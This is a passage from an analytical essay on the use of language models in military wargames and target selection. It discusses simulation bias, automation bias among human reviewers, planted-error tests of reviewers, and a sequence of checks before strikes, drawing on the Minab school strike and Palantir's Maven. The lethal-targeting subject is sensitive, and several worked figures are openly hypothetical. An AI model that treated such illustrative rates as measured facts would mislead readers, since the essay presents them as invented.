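Past conflicts are a partial substitute. Snow Globe can load 496 historical crises from a research dataset, which Brennan and colleagues treat as ready-made games. Testers could also run each crisis many times and check whether the simulated frequencies are well calibrated, as they would check a forecaster's probabilities. But the LLM's training data probably includes how those crises ended, and changing the names might not be enough to disguise one as recognizable as the Cuban Missile Crisis.

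As with functions built in Maven, a successful validation applies only to the model the testers used. GPT-3.5 leaned less towards diplomacy than Mistral 7B, so replacing one with the other could change how the simulated enemy commander behaves. A staff can avoid this by keeping one version, since a model like Mistral 7B runs on a gaming laptop and need never change, but its weaknesses would remain too. The staff can also replay a fixed set of games after every change. Differences in the results would show that the behaviour had shifted, but not which version is closer to a real enemy.

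### Data about people or data about models

Panda and Reddie object to all-LLM wargames on more basic grounds. They see a wargame as a way to study human judgement under pressure. Observers can see which intelligence a player ignores, or how a team talks itself into an attack, and learn the reasons in the discussion afterwards. They consider it a category error to treat a game between LLMs as the same thing, because it turns the exercise into a search for the best move and produces data about LLMs rather than people. Since nobody can fully explain why a model acts as it does, they regard such games as a more opaque version of the algorithmic simulations that analysts already have. They would keep people as players and use LLMs to prepare answers to players' requests for information, or to sort hundreds of pages of notes after the game.

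The objection is convincing when the question is about people. If the commander asks whether the enemy's general will lose his nerve when the first tanks get across, the LLM's answer reflects its prompt and whatever its training text contained about generals. The objection is weaker when human judgement matters little. A physics-based model can estimate how long 16 vehicles need to cross Bear, and an LLM that only supplies the plans cannot change how that time is calculated, although it determines which plans get tested.

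Games with human players have a similar gap. An officer from the commander's own side often plays the enemy general, so the moves show how that side imagines its enemy. Kevin Mather, who leads the GenWar Lab, drew this distinction in his interview with AFCEA. He said that whether an LLM can replicate an adversary is a much harder question than whether it can play at all. A slightly easier question is whether it can replicate the people who stand in for the adversary. Agencies could test that now by giving human teams and LLMs the same games. An LLM that passed would be a cheap substitute for the human team, but it would presumably share the team's misconceptions about the enemy.

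### What a thousand runs add

Low cost is the main attraction of all-LLM games. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* describes today's wargames as costly and opaque, and predicts that wider access to AI tools will bring more diverse ideas into foreign policy. Scale AI promises to run thousands of scenarios in parallel, and the US Air Force has asked for games in which AI agents represent "every entity", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Andrew Mara, a senior manager at APL, makes a more modest claim. He told Breaking Defense that he wants hundreds of quick games to turn up strange outliers and recurring patterns for people to think through, rather than to find "the answer".

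An outlier can be valuable however the LLM arrived at it. Suppose that in one game out of a thousand, the enemy's infantry wades through a shallow stretch upstream and attacks the bridgehead from behind. An engineer can measure the depth there. If the ford exists, the commander has learned to guard it, even though the idea came up only once.

Patterns are less dependable. If the crossing succeeds in 60 percent of the games, that percentage describes the LLMs and the rules, and nobody can check it at the river. More games will not correct it either. Suppose the real chance of success is 40 percent and the simulation overstates it because the LLM playing the enemy never blows up a bridge. The typical error of an estimate from n games is

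typical error = √(bias² + p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the simulated success rate, here 0.6, and the bias is 0.2. With 20 games the typical error is about 23 percentage points, and with 1,000 games it is still 20. The statistical margin of error, meanwhile, shrinks from about 21 points to 3. After 20 games an analyst would report a success rate between 39 and 81 percent, which includes the true figure. After 1,000 games the range would be 57 to 63 percent, which looks much more precise and excludes it.

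A shared bias also limits exploration. In each simulation in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, the same LLM controlled every nation, which is a sensible way to compare models. In a commander's simulation, this would give attacker and defender the same biases. If the LLM tends to choose the widest bridge, both sides will repeatedly mass there. An idea with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in each game has about a 63 percent chance of appearing at least once in a thousand games, but no number of games will produce an idea that the LLM never generates. Using different LLMs for the two sides should help, but less than one might expect, because developers train them on much of the same public text. According to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, biases found in commercial models could also plausibly persist after retraining for military use.

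A staff with time for a thousand games would learn more by varying its assumptions than by repeating one setup. Suppose it varies five assumptions with two options each, including whether the enemy destroys bridges, whether infantry can use the ford and which of two LLMs plays the enemy. That makes 32 combinations, or 960 games if each is played thirty times. Each option then appears in 480 games, which is enough to measure each assumption's average effect in the simulation to within about six percentage points. If the success rate drops from 70 to 20 percent when the enemy destroys bridges, the commander has a good reason to have scouts look for explosives under Bear before choosing where to cross, even though neither figure is a forecast and the size of the drop may be wrong.

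## How much human checking does AI output need, and does it catch the errors?

A language model saves a staff time on a task only if

G + C + p × R < H

where G is the time it takes to generate an output, including writing the question, and C is the time it takes to check it. A share p of the outputs need repair, which takes R on average, and H is the time the task takes by hand.

In the earlier example, an LLM condenses forty reports into one page. An analyst doing this by hand might spend three hours and twenty minutes reading and forty minutes writing. The LLM does the writing, but a full check still means reading all forty reports. If one page in four needs a forty-minute repair, that adds ten minutes on average, so the job takes three and a half hours instead of four. Checking only the cited passages might take an hour, but it would not catch omissions.

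The inequality does not count errors that the check misses. A company can estimate the harm from those errors in working hours and add it to the left-hand side. Nobody can sensibly do that for a strike on the wrong house, so a tool may satisfy the inequality and still be unfit for choosing targets.

### Prose and marks on a map

In March 2026 an anonymous defence official told MIT Technology Review how the Pentagon might use generative AI to rank targets. According to the Ukrainian news site Focus, which summarised the remarks, staff could feed a list of possible targets into a system on a classified network and ask it to rank them, taking into account factors such as where aircraft are. People would then be responsible for checking the results. The official offered this as an example and would neither confirm nor deny that the Pentagon works this way. The official also said that generative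 AI shortens the process, but did not say by how much once people have to double-check the results. Whether it saves any time depends on how long that checking takes.

Maven's older interface made users look at the data on a map themselves. According to the article, the results of generative models are easier to access but harder to verify. An analyst can check a detection model's label against the image beneath it at a glance.

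Suppose an LLM ranks sixty air-defence sites and writes that site 12 comes third "because it covers the bombers' route and two aircraft are already nearby". To check that sentence, an officer needs the radar's range, the planned route and the current position of the aircraft, which may be in three different systems. Even if all three facts are correct, site 40 might be a better choice for third place. Checking the order means comparing site 12 with sites the officer may never have read about, and there are 1,770 possible pairs among sixty sites.

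Good writing also makes readers less suspicious. A clear, specific paragraph from a person is some evidence that the person understood the material, but an LLM writes just as clearly when it is wrong. Kane and Chaudhry warn that operators may defer too much to articulate recommendations with precise coordinates.

### A thousand nominations, twenty reviewers

Suppose a staff receives 1,000 target nominations in a day, the number of targets American forces struck in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. If a proper review takes 30 minutes, reviewing them all takes 500 hours. A cell of 20 people, the size the Army used in its Maven exercises, would have to work 25 hours each that day. If all 20 work 12-hour shifts and only review nominations, they have 240 hours, or about 14 minutes per nomination.

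Suppose also that 2 percent of the nominations are wrong and that reviewers catch 80 percent of those. They stop 16 of the 20 wrong nominations, and four go through. Both rates are invented, and the 80 percent may be too high, because a reviewer who catches that share in 30 minutes will probably catch fewer in 14. If reviewers catch 50 percent, ten wrong nominations go through.

Rare errors are also easier to miss. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for particular objects in simulated luggage scans. People missed 7 percent of the objects when half of the scans contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the scans did. Reading a target folder is a different task, but a reviewer who has just approved forty good nominations in a row is likely to expect the next one to be good too.

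Reviewers can also reject sound nominations. If they reject 5 percent of the 980 sound ones, the force loses 49 legitimate targets, and commanders who notice this may press reviewers to approve more.

The shortage of time depends on how the force organises the work:

| Arrangement | Time per nomination |
|---|---|
| 20 reviewers, one day | 14 minutes |
| 42 reviewers, one day | 30 minutes |
| 20 reviewers, ten days before the attack | 2 hours 24 minutes |
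| 20 reviewers, one day, with 5 minutes for each of 800 routine sites | 52 minutes for each of the other 200 |

Forty-two reviewers is a small number compared with the more than 2,000 people in the targeting cell of 2003, so a force that wanted full reviews could staff them. Reviews of fixed sites such as radar stations can start early, though they go out of date as people move in and out of buildings. Spending most of the review time on difficult cases makes sense only if staff can tell which cases are difficult. A database entry that listed the school in Minab as a naval facility could have led staff to treat it as a routine site.

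### Accepting wrong advice and missing what the machine missed

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when an analyst accepts the label "missile transporter" although the picture shows a water tanker. An error of omission is failing to act because the system raised no alert. For example, an analyst may not look for signs of children at a site because nothing on the screen suggests a school.

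Errors of omission are harder for reviewers to catch, since there is no statement to check. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured them in a simulated flight task with 80 students. Some students had only the instruments, and others also had a computer that usually alerted them to events. When the computer missed events that the instruments showed, the students who had it responded to 59 percent of them, while those without it responded to 97 percent of the same events. The students with the computer had partly stopped looking at the instruments.

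Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to study how people respond to advice in a military task. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

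Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. A little familiarity therefore seems to make people more willing to follow an AI than none. After AI advice, participants who had failed every practice round changed their answers more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect score.

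Changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, since good advice could correct a wrong answer. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) later counted the mistakes separately. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the American army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

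The cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of these trials and the public in 9.0 percent. The denominators include trials in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimates were 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

Military education may explain part of this gap, but the groups differed in other ways. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 percent, barely better than guessing between two options. The gap remained after an adjustment for practice scores, though five rounds measure skill only roughly. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and those who did made only 20 such mistakes.

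Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that undue distrust was more common than undue trust. The published counts cast doubt on this. According to the paper, they cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and about four-ninths of those rounds came with AI advice, for a total of about 524 trials. The table contains 516, nearly all of them, so it appears to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who started with the right answer and kept it would then count as having rejected correct advice.

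### People who check an LLM's text

Identifying an aircraft takes seconds, and the evidence is in the picture. An analyst who checks an LLM's assessment has to read documents and notice what is missing, so experiments with text are more relevant. The ones described here, however, did not test intelligence analysts and used models that are now old.

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) ran one of the largest experiments on this question, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. About half of them worked on a business problem that the researchers had designed to mislead GPT-4. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything necessary, but details in the interview notes changed the answer. Consultants working without AI were right about 84 percent of the time, and those with GPT-4 between 60 and 70 percent. The consultants were highly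 educated, but many still accepted a conclusion that a careful reading of the notes they had been given would have overturned. An intelligence assessment would contain the same kind of error if it relied on a tidy database entry and overlooked a field report that contradicted it.

LLM explanations do not reliably help people catch errors. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024), Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. Some read an LLM's explanation, and others read passages from a search engine. The first group worked faster and was about as accurate overall, but relied too heavily on the explanation when it was wrong. Showing people LLM explanations both for and against each claim reduced this overreliance, but did not make them significantly more accurate than people who read the search passages. Providing both the passages and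 the explanation was no better than providing the passages alone.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect among 308 participants. An explanation made people more likely to accept an LLM's answer, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the LLM also provided sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. These results suggest that a military system should show reviewers the original passage, because the LLM's explanation of its conclusion may make a wrong nomination more convincing.

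### Training, time and experience

General training in how to use an LLM can make people's answers less accurate. In the consultants' experiment, those who received an introduction to writing prompts for GPT-4 were right about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent for those who used GPT-4 without the introduction. The introduction may have made consultants more confident in the tool.

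Training people about automation bias itself has worked better. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that it reduced errors of commission (following wrong advice) but not errors of omission (missing problems the computer didn't flag). This is plausible, because people can only follow a warning to check the computer's advice when the computer gives some.

Cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent of cases) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6 percent). Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying on such a description is sensible if it is accurate, but in the experiment the "tested" advisers were wrong just as often as the others. If an office describes a newly installed model as tested because an earlier version was, reviewers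 who rely on that description will accept more of the model's errors.

According to Klare, many analysts say that shrinking review time increases the risk of error. The aircraft experiment provides modest support for this. Participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers after AI advice in the harder rounds, which had shorter time limits. Those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the result does not isolate the effect of time.

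Some of the best-known evidence about rushed reviews is disputed, including an Israeli officer's account of spending 20 seconds on each Lavender target. He gave the account to Yuval Abraham, a journalist for +972 and its Hebrew sister site Local Call, and The Guardian also published it. Kahn and colleagues cite later reporting by The Washington Post and think the early accounts of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept. Even if they are right, a reviewer with more time would still have needed information that Lavender had not already used.

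A more accurate system can also make its reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a new model halves the share of wrong nominations in the example from 2 to 1 percent, but reviewers relax and catch only 50 percent of the wrong ones instead of 80. Five wrong nominations would then get through each day instead of four. A force that upgrades its model should therefore retest its reviewers as well as the model.

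Among participants in the nine-country study who had done badly in practice, those with more background in AI made better use of its corrections, and their accuracy after changing a wrong answer rose from about 50 to nearly 70 percent. But people who stop doing the work themselves may lose the skill they need to check it. After doctors at four Polish centres began using AI in some colonoscopies, the share of colonoscopies without AI in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28 to 22 percent (Budzyń et al., 2025). The study was not a randomised experiment, so other changes may have contributed. Junior intelligence analysts who only correct drafts may have even less of this skill, because they never learned to write an assessment from raw reports.

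### A second reader with the same folder

Adding a second reviewer could reduce the number of errors that get through. If two reviewers each catch 80 percent of errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2). Fewer than one of the 20 wrong nominations in the example would then go through on an average day.

But reviewers who read the same folder tend to miss the same things. Suppose three of the four nominations that got past the first reviewer contain a false database entry that nothing else in the folder contradicts. However many more people read the folder, they can catch at most the fourth nomination, but a reviewer who also had a satellite image from last week might catch the other three.

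Reading every nomination twice also halves the time for each reading, from about 14 minutes to 7 for the cell of 20, so a second reading might even lower the number of errors caught. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to overlook events that the computer missed and to follow its wrong instructions. Each person may also rely on the other to have checked.

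Using a second language model to compare a draft with its sources takes almost no staff time and can be useful. It may flag that a summary has dropped the word "reportedly" from the original report. If the report itself is false, however, both models receive the same false text. Models also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one widely used set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. An analyst should therefore give a second model's agreement less weight than that of a second informant who does not know the first.

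### Approval without control

Officials emphasise that a person decides. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in the spring of 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions" (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote a post in which Admiral Cooper wrote that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and that AI can cut processes that take hours or days to seconds. Both claims can hold if the seconds cover only data gathering, but if they also include human review, the person may do little more than approve the AI's output.

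Whether human checking is adequate was a central concern at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or a contractor, so the hearing is a better source on critics' fears than on how long reviewers take or how often they withhold approval.

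A force could measure whether its reviewers have real control by planting nominations known to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers stop. A safeguard would have to remove the rest before anyone could act on them. This would be a better measure than the share of nominations the reviewers reject, which may be low either because they approve everything or because the nominations are good. Airports test their luggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into the scans. The Pentagon does not appear to have published results from such a test for Maven.

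Defenders of AI in targeting can reply that people make deadly mistakes without it, sometimes by overruling a machine that was right. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The Navy's own inquiry found instead that Aegis had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

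In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these accidents partly to failures in the automated system that tracked and identified aircraft, and partly to an organisational habit of relying on its automatic settings.

The reply is a good objection to the idea that removing AI would make targeting safe, but a weaker defence of human review, because stress and haste also affect people who check a machine's work. It also doesn't account for volume. Suppose a staff without AI handles 100 targets a day and gets 4 percent wrong, while a staff with AI handles 1,000 and gets 1 percent wrong after review. Each target is a quarter as likely to be wrong, but the number of mistakes rises from four a day to ten. A force could measure the real rates by giving the same folders, with the same planted errors, to one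 staff with AI and one without, and counting how many of the errors each one approves.

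## Which checks should an output pass before it informs a lethal decision?

The errors described so far require different checks. Comparing a draft with its sources exposes an invented battalion, but it doesn't show whether an informant lied. A new photograph may reveal a playground but can't show who ordered the diesel. A staff that wants to base a strike partly on a language model's output therefore needs several checks, starting before anyone uses the model and continuing after the strike.

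American rules already require some of these checks. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, issues the directives on analysis. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015), or ICD 203, covers how analysts must handle sources, assumptions and alternative explanations, and its *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, or ICD 206, covers citations. Neither mentions language models, although ODNI reapproved ICD 203 in June 2023, according to its *IC Analytic Standards*. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting doctrine adds more checks once somebody nominates a target.

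The table lists the checks in working order.

| Check | Main error it catches | Status in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Test on the real task | A model unfit for the job | Not covered by either directive |
| Label for AI use | A machine's draft that passes for an analyst's | Required when citing public or commercial information; otherwise a proposal |
| Claims traced to original sources | Invented facts, false citations, lost caveats | Required for designated products |
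| Date of the newest evidence | Stale information | Required where age affects the quality of a source |
| Search for contrary evidence | One-sided questions | Analysts must consider contrary information; a separate search is a proposal |
| Source the model did not use | Planted or copied reports | Proposal |
| Current imagery | Changes in how people use a site | Reported as common practice |
| Vetting by intelligence agencies | A wrong account of what the target does | Optional |
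| Legal and civilian-harm review | Unlawful attacks, harm to people nearby | Legal compliance required |
| Named person who can refuse | Approval by default | Commander must approve; a reviewer's veto is a proposal |
| Log | Errors that nobody can trace later | Partly required |
| Comparison after the strike | Repeated errors | Damage assessment is doctrine; an error rate for the model is a proposal |

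### Testing the model before anyone relies on it

A force should first test the model on the job it will do. For a model that drafts target assessments, testers need past cases with known answers and the reports available at the time, in their original languages. Some cases should contain decoys, copied reports, or buildings whose use has changed, such as a school in a former barracks.

ODNI's ICD 203 requires agencies to evaluate their finished products regularly but sets no test for the software that drafts them. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* presents this gap as an open research question from an Air Force intelligence staff. The staff wants to know how to verify that an LLM meets the directive's standards when it can invent sources and produce different outputs from identical inputs.

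Testers can run each case several times and count how many claims the cited passages support. These checks can't establish whether alternative explanations affected a model's conclusion, because the model may produce a paragraph about alternatives that had no influence on it.

The number of cases determines what a good result is worth. If a model makes no serious error in n independent cases, the highest error rate p that is still reasonably compatible with this result satisfies

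(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives a rate of about 3/n. After 30 clean cases, the model might still fail about one time in ten. Showing that it fails less than one time in a hundred takes about 300 clean cases. If experts need four hours to prepare and grade each case, that is 1,200 hours of work.

The force has to repeat the test when the model changes, but the second round takes less work because the cases and answers already exist. Testers should compare the old and new models case by case. Both might fail six cases out of 300, but if the new model's six failures are all schools, it is worse for this job. Some cases should stay secret from the developer, who could otherwise tune the model to them.

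Testing should produce a measured error rate and limits on use. A force might approve a model to summarise up to 20 reports in English or Persian, but not to describe a building's present use or generate coordinates. Even a large test can't cover deceptions that the enemy hasn't tried yet. Errors in the official answers can also distort the results. If the records list a school as a barracks, the test will score a model as correct for repeating the mistake.

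### From the draft back to its sources

The LLM's draft about the walled compound illustrates how the later checks work. It contains four errors: an invented battalion, missiles where report 4 mentions only trucks, a caretaker mistaken for Colonel Maren, and gossip from a guard's cousin presented as the guard's own report. In this example, an officer wants to nominate the compound for attack based on the draft. The working times below are invented but plausible.

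The software should label the draft with the model's name and version, the prompt and the documents it retrieved. In the ship case, officials learned only shortly before the boarding that a chatbot had been involved. In December 2024 ODNI updated ICS 206-01, its standard for citing public and commercial information, to cover AI. Pangea Research, which explains the standard for practitioners, says analysts must now treat an AI tool as a source and give readers enough detail to judge its output. A retired Army intelligence officer told Federal News Network that the standard applies to all-source analysis across the agencies. It is less clear whether the standard covers an LLM that has summarised only secret reports, because it concerns public and commercial information.

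Adding a label takes almost no effort if the software does it. But a label doesn't correct errors, and readers may stop noticing it if every document carries the same one.

Next, an analyst traces every claim to its source. ODNI's ICD 206 requires a citation wherever a specific part of the analysis depends on a source, and the citation should lead to the "most original source" that presents the information in usable form. The analyst therefore cites report 4 itself, not an LLM's summary of it. In the compound example, the analyst deletes the reference to the battalion, changes "missiles" to "trucks" and restores the reference to the guard's cousin. At five minutes per claim, a draft with twelve claims takes an hour to check.

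The check misses the confusion over Maren because each half of that claim matches its source. It also misses lies told by a source and relevant reports that the draft left out. ICD 206 applies only to disseminated products of the types that agencies designate, so it doesn't cover a chatbot's answer on an analyst's screen, even if that answer persuades the analyst to nominate a target.

The analyst also records the date of the newest evidence for each important claim. ICD 206 requires a citation to include a note on timing when the information is much older or newer than the document that contains it. The newest report on the compound is three days old, but the guard's cousin last visited in the autumn. Software can read the date on a document, but the analyst has to read the text to find the date of the visit. Doing this for all twelve claims might take ten minutes, and it does not catch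 recent information that is false.

### Looking for reasons not to strike

A draft that passes these checks may still answer a biased question. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) argues that confirmation bias led American personnel to misread ambiguous information before the 2015 strike on the Kunduz hospital and the 2021 strike on the aid worker in Kabul. ODNI's ICD 203 requires analysts to assess plausible alternatives and acknowledge significant contrary information, but it doesn't require a second person to look for that information.

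For a lethal decision, somebody should look for evidence that the target is civilian. Before reading the draft, a second analyst lists what the files should contain if the compound is civilian, such as deliveries, customers or a business registration, and then searches for these things. An LLM is useful here because a false lead takes only a few minutes to check. After an hour, the analyst finds that a water company rents the yard and employs a caretaker named Maren, who buys its diesel. The search can still miss a lot, because intelligence agencies collect information about enemies and may have little on a bakery.

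The commander should then ask for confirmation from a source that the model did not use and that has a different origin, because otherwise it may be another copy of the same story. ODNI's ICD 206 strongly encourages analysts to state which of their sources truly corroborate each other, but does not require them to obtain another one. If signals analysts find that the missile unit's radios are all transmitting from a valley 30 kilometres away, the case is weaker, but there could still be a depot at the compound. The request takes half an hour of staff time, but the answer may take days, and giving an informant a new task can endanger their life. An enemy who combines wooden launchers with fake radio traffic can defeat this check too.

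The next check is a fresh look at current imagery. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that people normally review planned targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this at Minab.

In that order, the software helps only if the human reviewer is already suspicious. As Albergotti points out, a reviewer with outdated information and no older image for comparison would have had little reason to doubt the target. Running the comparison on every target and showing the reviewer the differences would be better. At Minab, the differences included separate entrances, a playground and sports markings, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*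 (2026).

The new image of the compound shows one of the supposed missile transporters filling water tanks and the other under a tarpaulin. Comparing the images takes half an hour, plus the wait for a satellite and a clear sky. Satellite images can't show what is indoors, and a school may look abandoned during the holidays.

### Vetting, validation and refusal

The compound is a good candidate for optional vetting by intelligence agencies. The Joint Chiefs of Staff intend vetting to clarify risk and uncertainty, while the commander remains responsible for the strike. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command requested it before striking Minab.

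A sensible change would be to make vetting compulsory when the case for a target rests on an LLM's description or an old database entry. This would respect the Joint Chiefs of Staff's concern about overloading the agencies, since the requirement might not apply to most targets. Urgent cases could be vetted faster, because the Joint Chiefs' *Target Development Standards* (2016) defines a timeframe for expedited vetting.

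Validation, the next step, can catch an attack that would be unlawful on the stated facts, but it may miss errors in the facts themselves. If a folder describes a school as a naval facility, a lawyer can apply the law correctly and still approve a strike on the school. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) says that Claude drafted legal justifications for strikes in Iran, though it gives no source for this. If a system provides such drafts, lawyers should read the evidence first, because a fluent justification may make weak facts look settled.

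For precision weapons, under doctrine, a certified analyst also measures the aimpoint in three dimensions. This should catch coordinates that an LLM has made up, but it would not catch exact coordinates for the wrong building.

The civilian-harm review covers people near the target as well as mistakes about the target. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that attributed half of the civilian-harm incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification, so perfect identification would not have prevented the other half. Reviewers learn that villagers queue for water at the compound every morning. The legal and civilian-harm reviews together take an hour, and reviewers can't account for a family that arrives after the compound was last observed.

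A named person should be able to stop the process. The commander already can, but agencies that vet a target can't block the strike. One option is to record who confirmed each essential fact and let that person hold the target nomination until someone resolves their objection. After Minab, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether a human had verified the target, and Military Times reported later that month that they were still waiting for an official explanation. Recording a name beside each check would make that question easy to answer. It might also make people refuse too often for fear of blame, so the military should review refusals as well as approvals.

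In the example, the officer refuses and asks for another satellite pass, because the corrected case consists of some trucks, gossip from a guard's cousin and a vehicle under a tarpaulin.

The log preserves the prompt, the retrieved passages, the answer, every later edit and the result of each check. ODNI's ICD 206 requires agencies to keep a record of short-lived sources for at least a year, and lists chat transcripts among its examples. That example probably refers to chats between people, but the rule fits a chatbot equally well. A year is too short for lethal decisions. More than eight months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon still described its investigation as ongoing.

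### Comparing the strike with the folder

After a strike, analysts should compare what they find with each claim in the target folder. Secondary explosions may support a claim that a building held ammunition, while reports from residents may contradict it. Analysts should then include the results in the model's error rate and use any claims that proved false as cases in the next test.

This record can make the model look more accurate than it is, because nobody inspects the targets that reviewers refused. Suppose a model proposes 100 targets and reviewers refuse 20. The force attacks the other 80, and four turn out to be wrong. The model appears to have an error rate of 5 percent, but if ten of the refused targets were also wrong, its real rate was 14 percent. Analysts should therefore follow up at least a sample of the refused targets, such as the water company's yard.

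They should also report how many outcomes remain unknown. If analysts can establish what was at only 30 of the 80 sites, and four of those were wrong, the error rate for all the strikes could be anywhere from 5 to 68 percent.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation published with The Intercept, reports that civilian harm rose when the United States introduced early military AI in Somalia, and finds no evidence that the technology reduced it. AI may not have caused the rise, since the number of strikes or the rules for them may also have changed. A force that logged which model it used for each target could make a fairer comparison between similar strikes.

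*America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary published by Foreign Policy In Focus, criticises the lack of a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Commanders would resist pausing a whole campaign, but a narrower rule could suspend strikes only on targets with the same weakness, such as old imagery, while staff recheck them. This would have been possible within hours at Minab, because some Pentagon staff knew by then that American forces were responsible.

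### Automated checkers and Palantir's re-review tool

Software could perform several of these checks on every target. After the Minab strike, Palantir built tools to "re-review underlying intelligence" and look for reasons to disqualify a target, a source told Bloomberg in an investigation quoted by Hindustan Times. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which also relies on Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven. It can now flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has also added more open-source intelligence and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets.

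These changes address the right failures. The school had its own website and appeared in Iranian business listings, so a search of public sources could well have found it. The Decoder describes a similar proposal to check targets automatically against services such as Google Maps. But neither account of the new tools includes figures for how many bad targets they catch or how many valid ones they wrongly flag. Palantir also has a commercial interest in the tools' reputation, and TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that the company now emphasises civilian protection.

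The share of wrong targets a checker catches and the share of sound targets it flags by mistake both matter. Suppose a checker examines 1,000 targets, of which 20 are wrong. It flags 15 of the wrong ones and 10 percent of the 980 sound ones, for a total of 113 flags. Reviewers can concentrate on those 113 targets instead of all 1,000. But five wrong targets remain among the other 887, and reviewers may examine those less carefully because the software didn't flag them. The screen should therefore state which checks the software ran and which it couldn't run, because "no public map available" is a much weaker result than "public map shows a warehouse".

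An enemy can also exploit a checker. If American software searches public maps for schools, the enemy could register an ammunition depot as a school. This is a reason to send flagged targets to a person instead of deleting them automatically. According to The Yeshiva World, Pentagon officials say that Maven does not remove targets on its own.

Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative database. The 2016 targeting standards allow only certain user accounts to change the database's validated records, while other analysts submit requests for review. This protects the records from careless edits but can delay corrections. A useful safeguard would be to put a target on hold while a correction request is open.

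This check would help only if the analyst's observation reached the database, and the 2019 note on Minab did not. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to that database. It dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late.

Before relying on the re-review tool, the Pentagon should test it the same way as human reviewers, with errors planted in old target folders. Publishing the share of planted errors it caught and the share of sound folders it wrongly flagged would let outsiders judge the tool without revealing any real target.

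### Checking without losing the advantage of speed

One objection is that the checks remove the reason for using a language model. For the compound, they take 250 minutes of staff time, not counting the vetting or the wait for new sources. At that rate, 1,000 targets would take about 4,170 hours, or more than 17 days for twenty people working 12-hour shifts.

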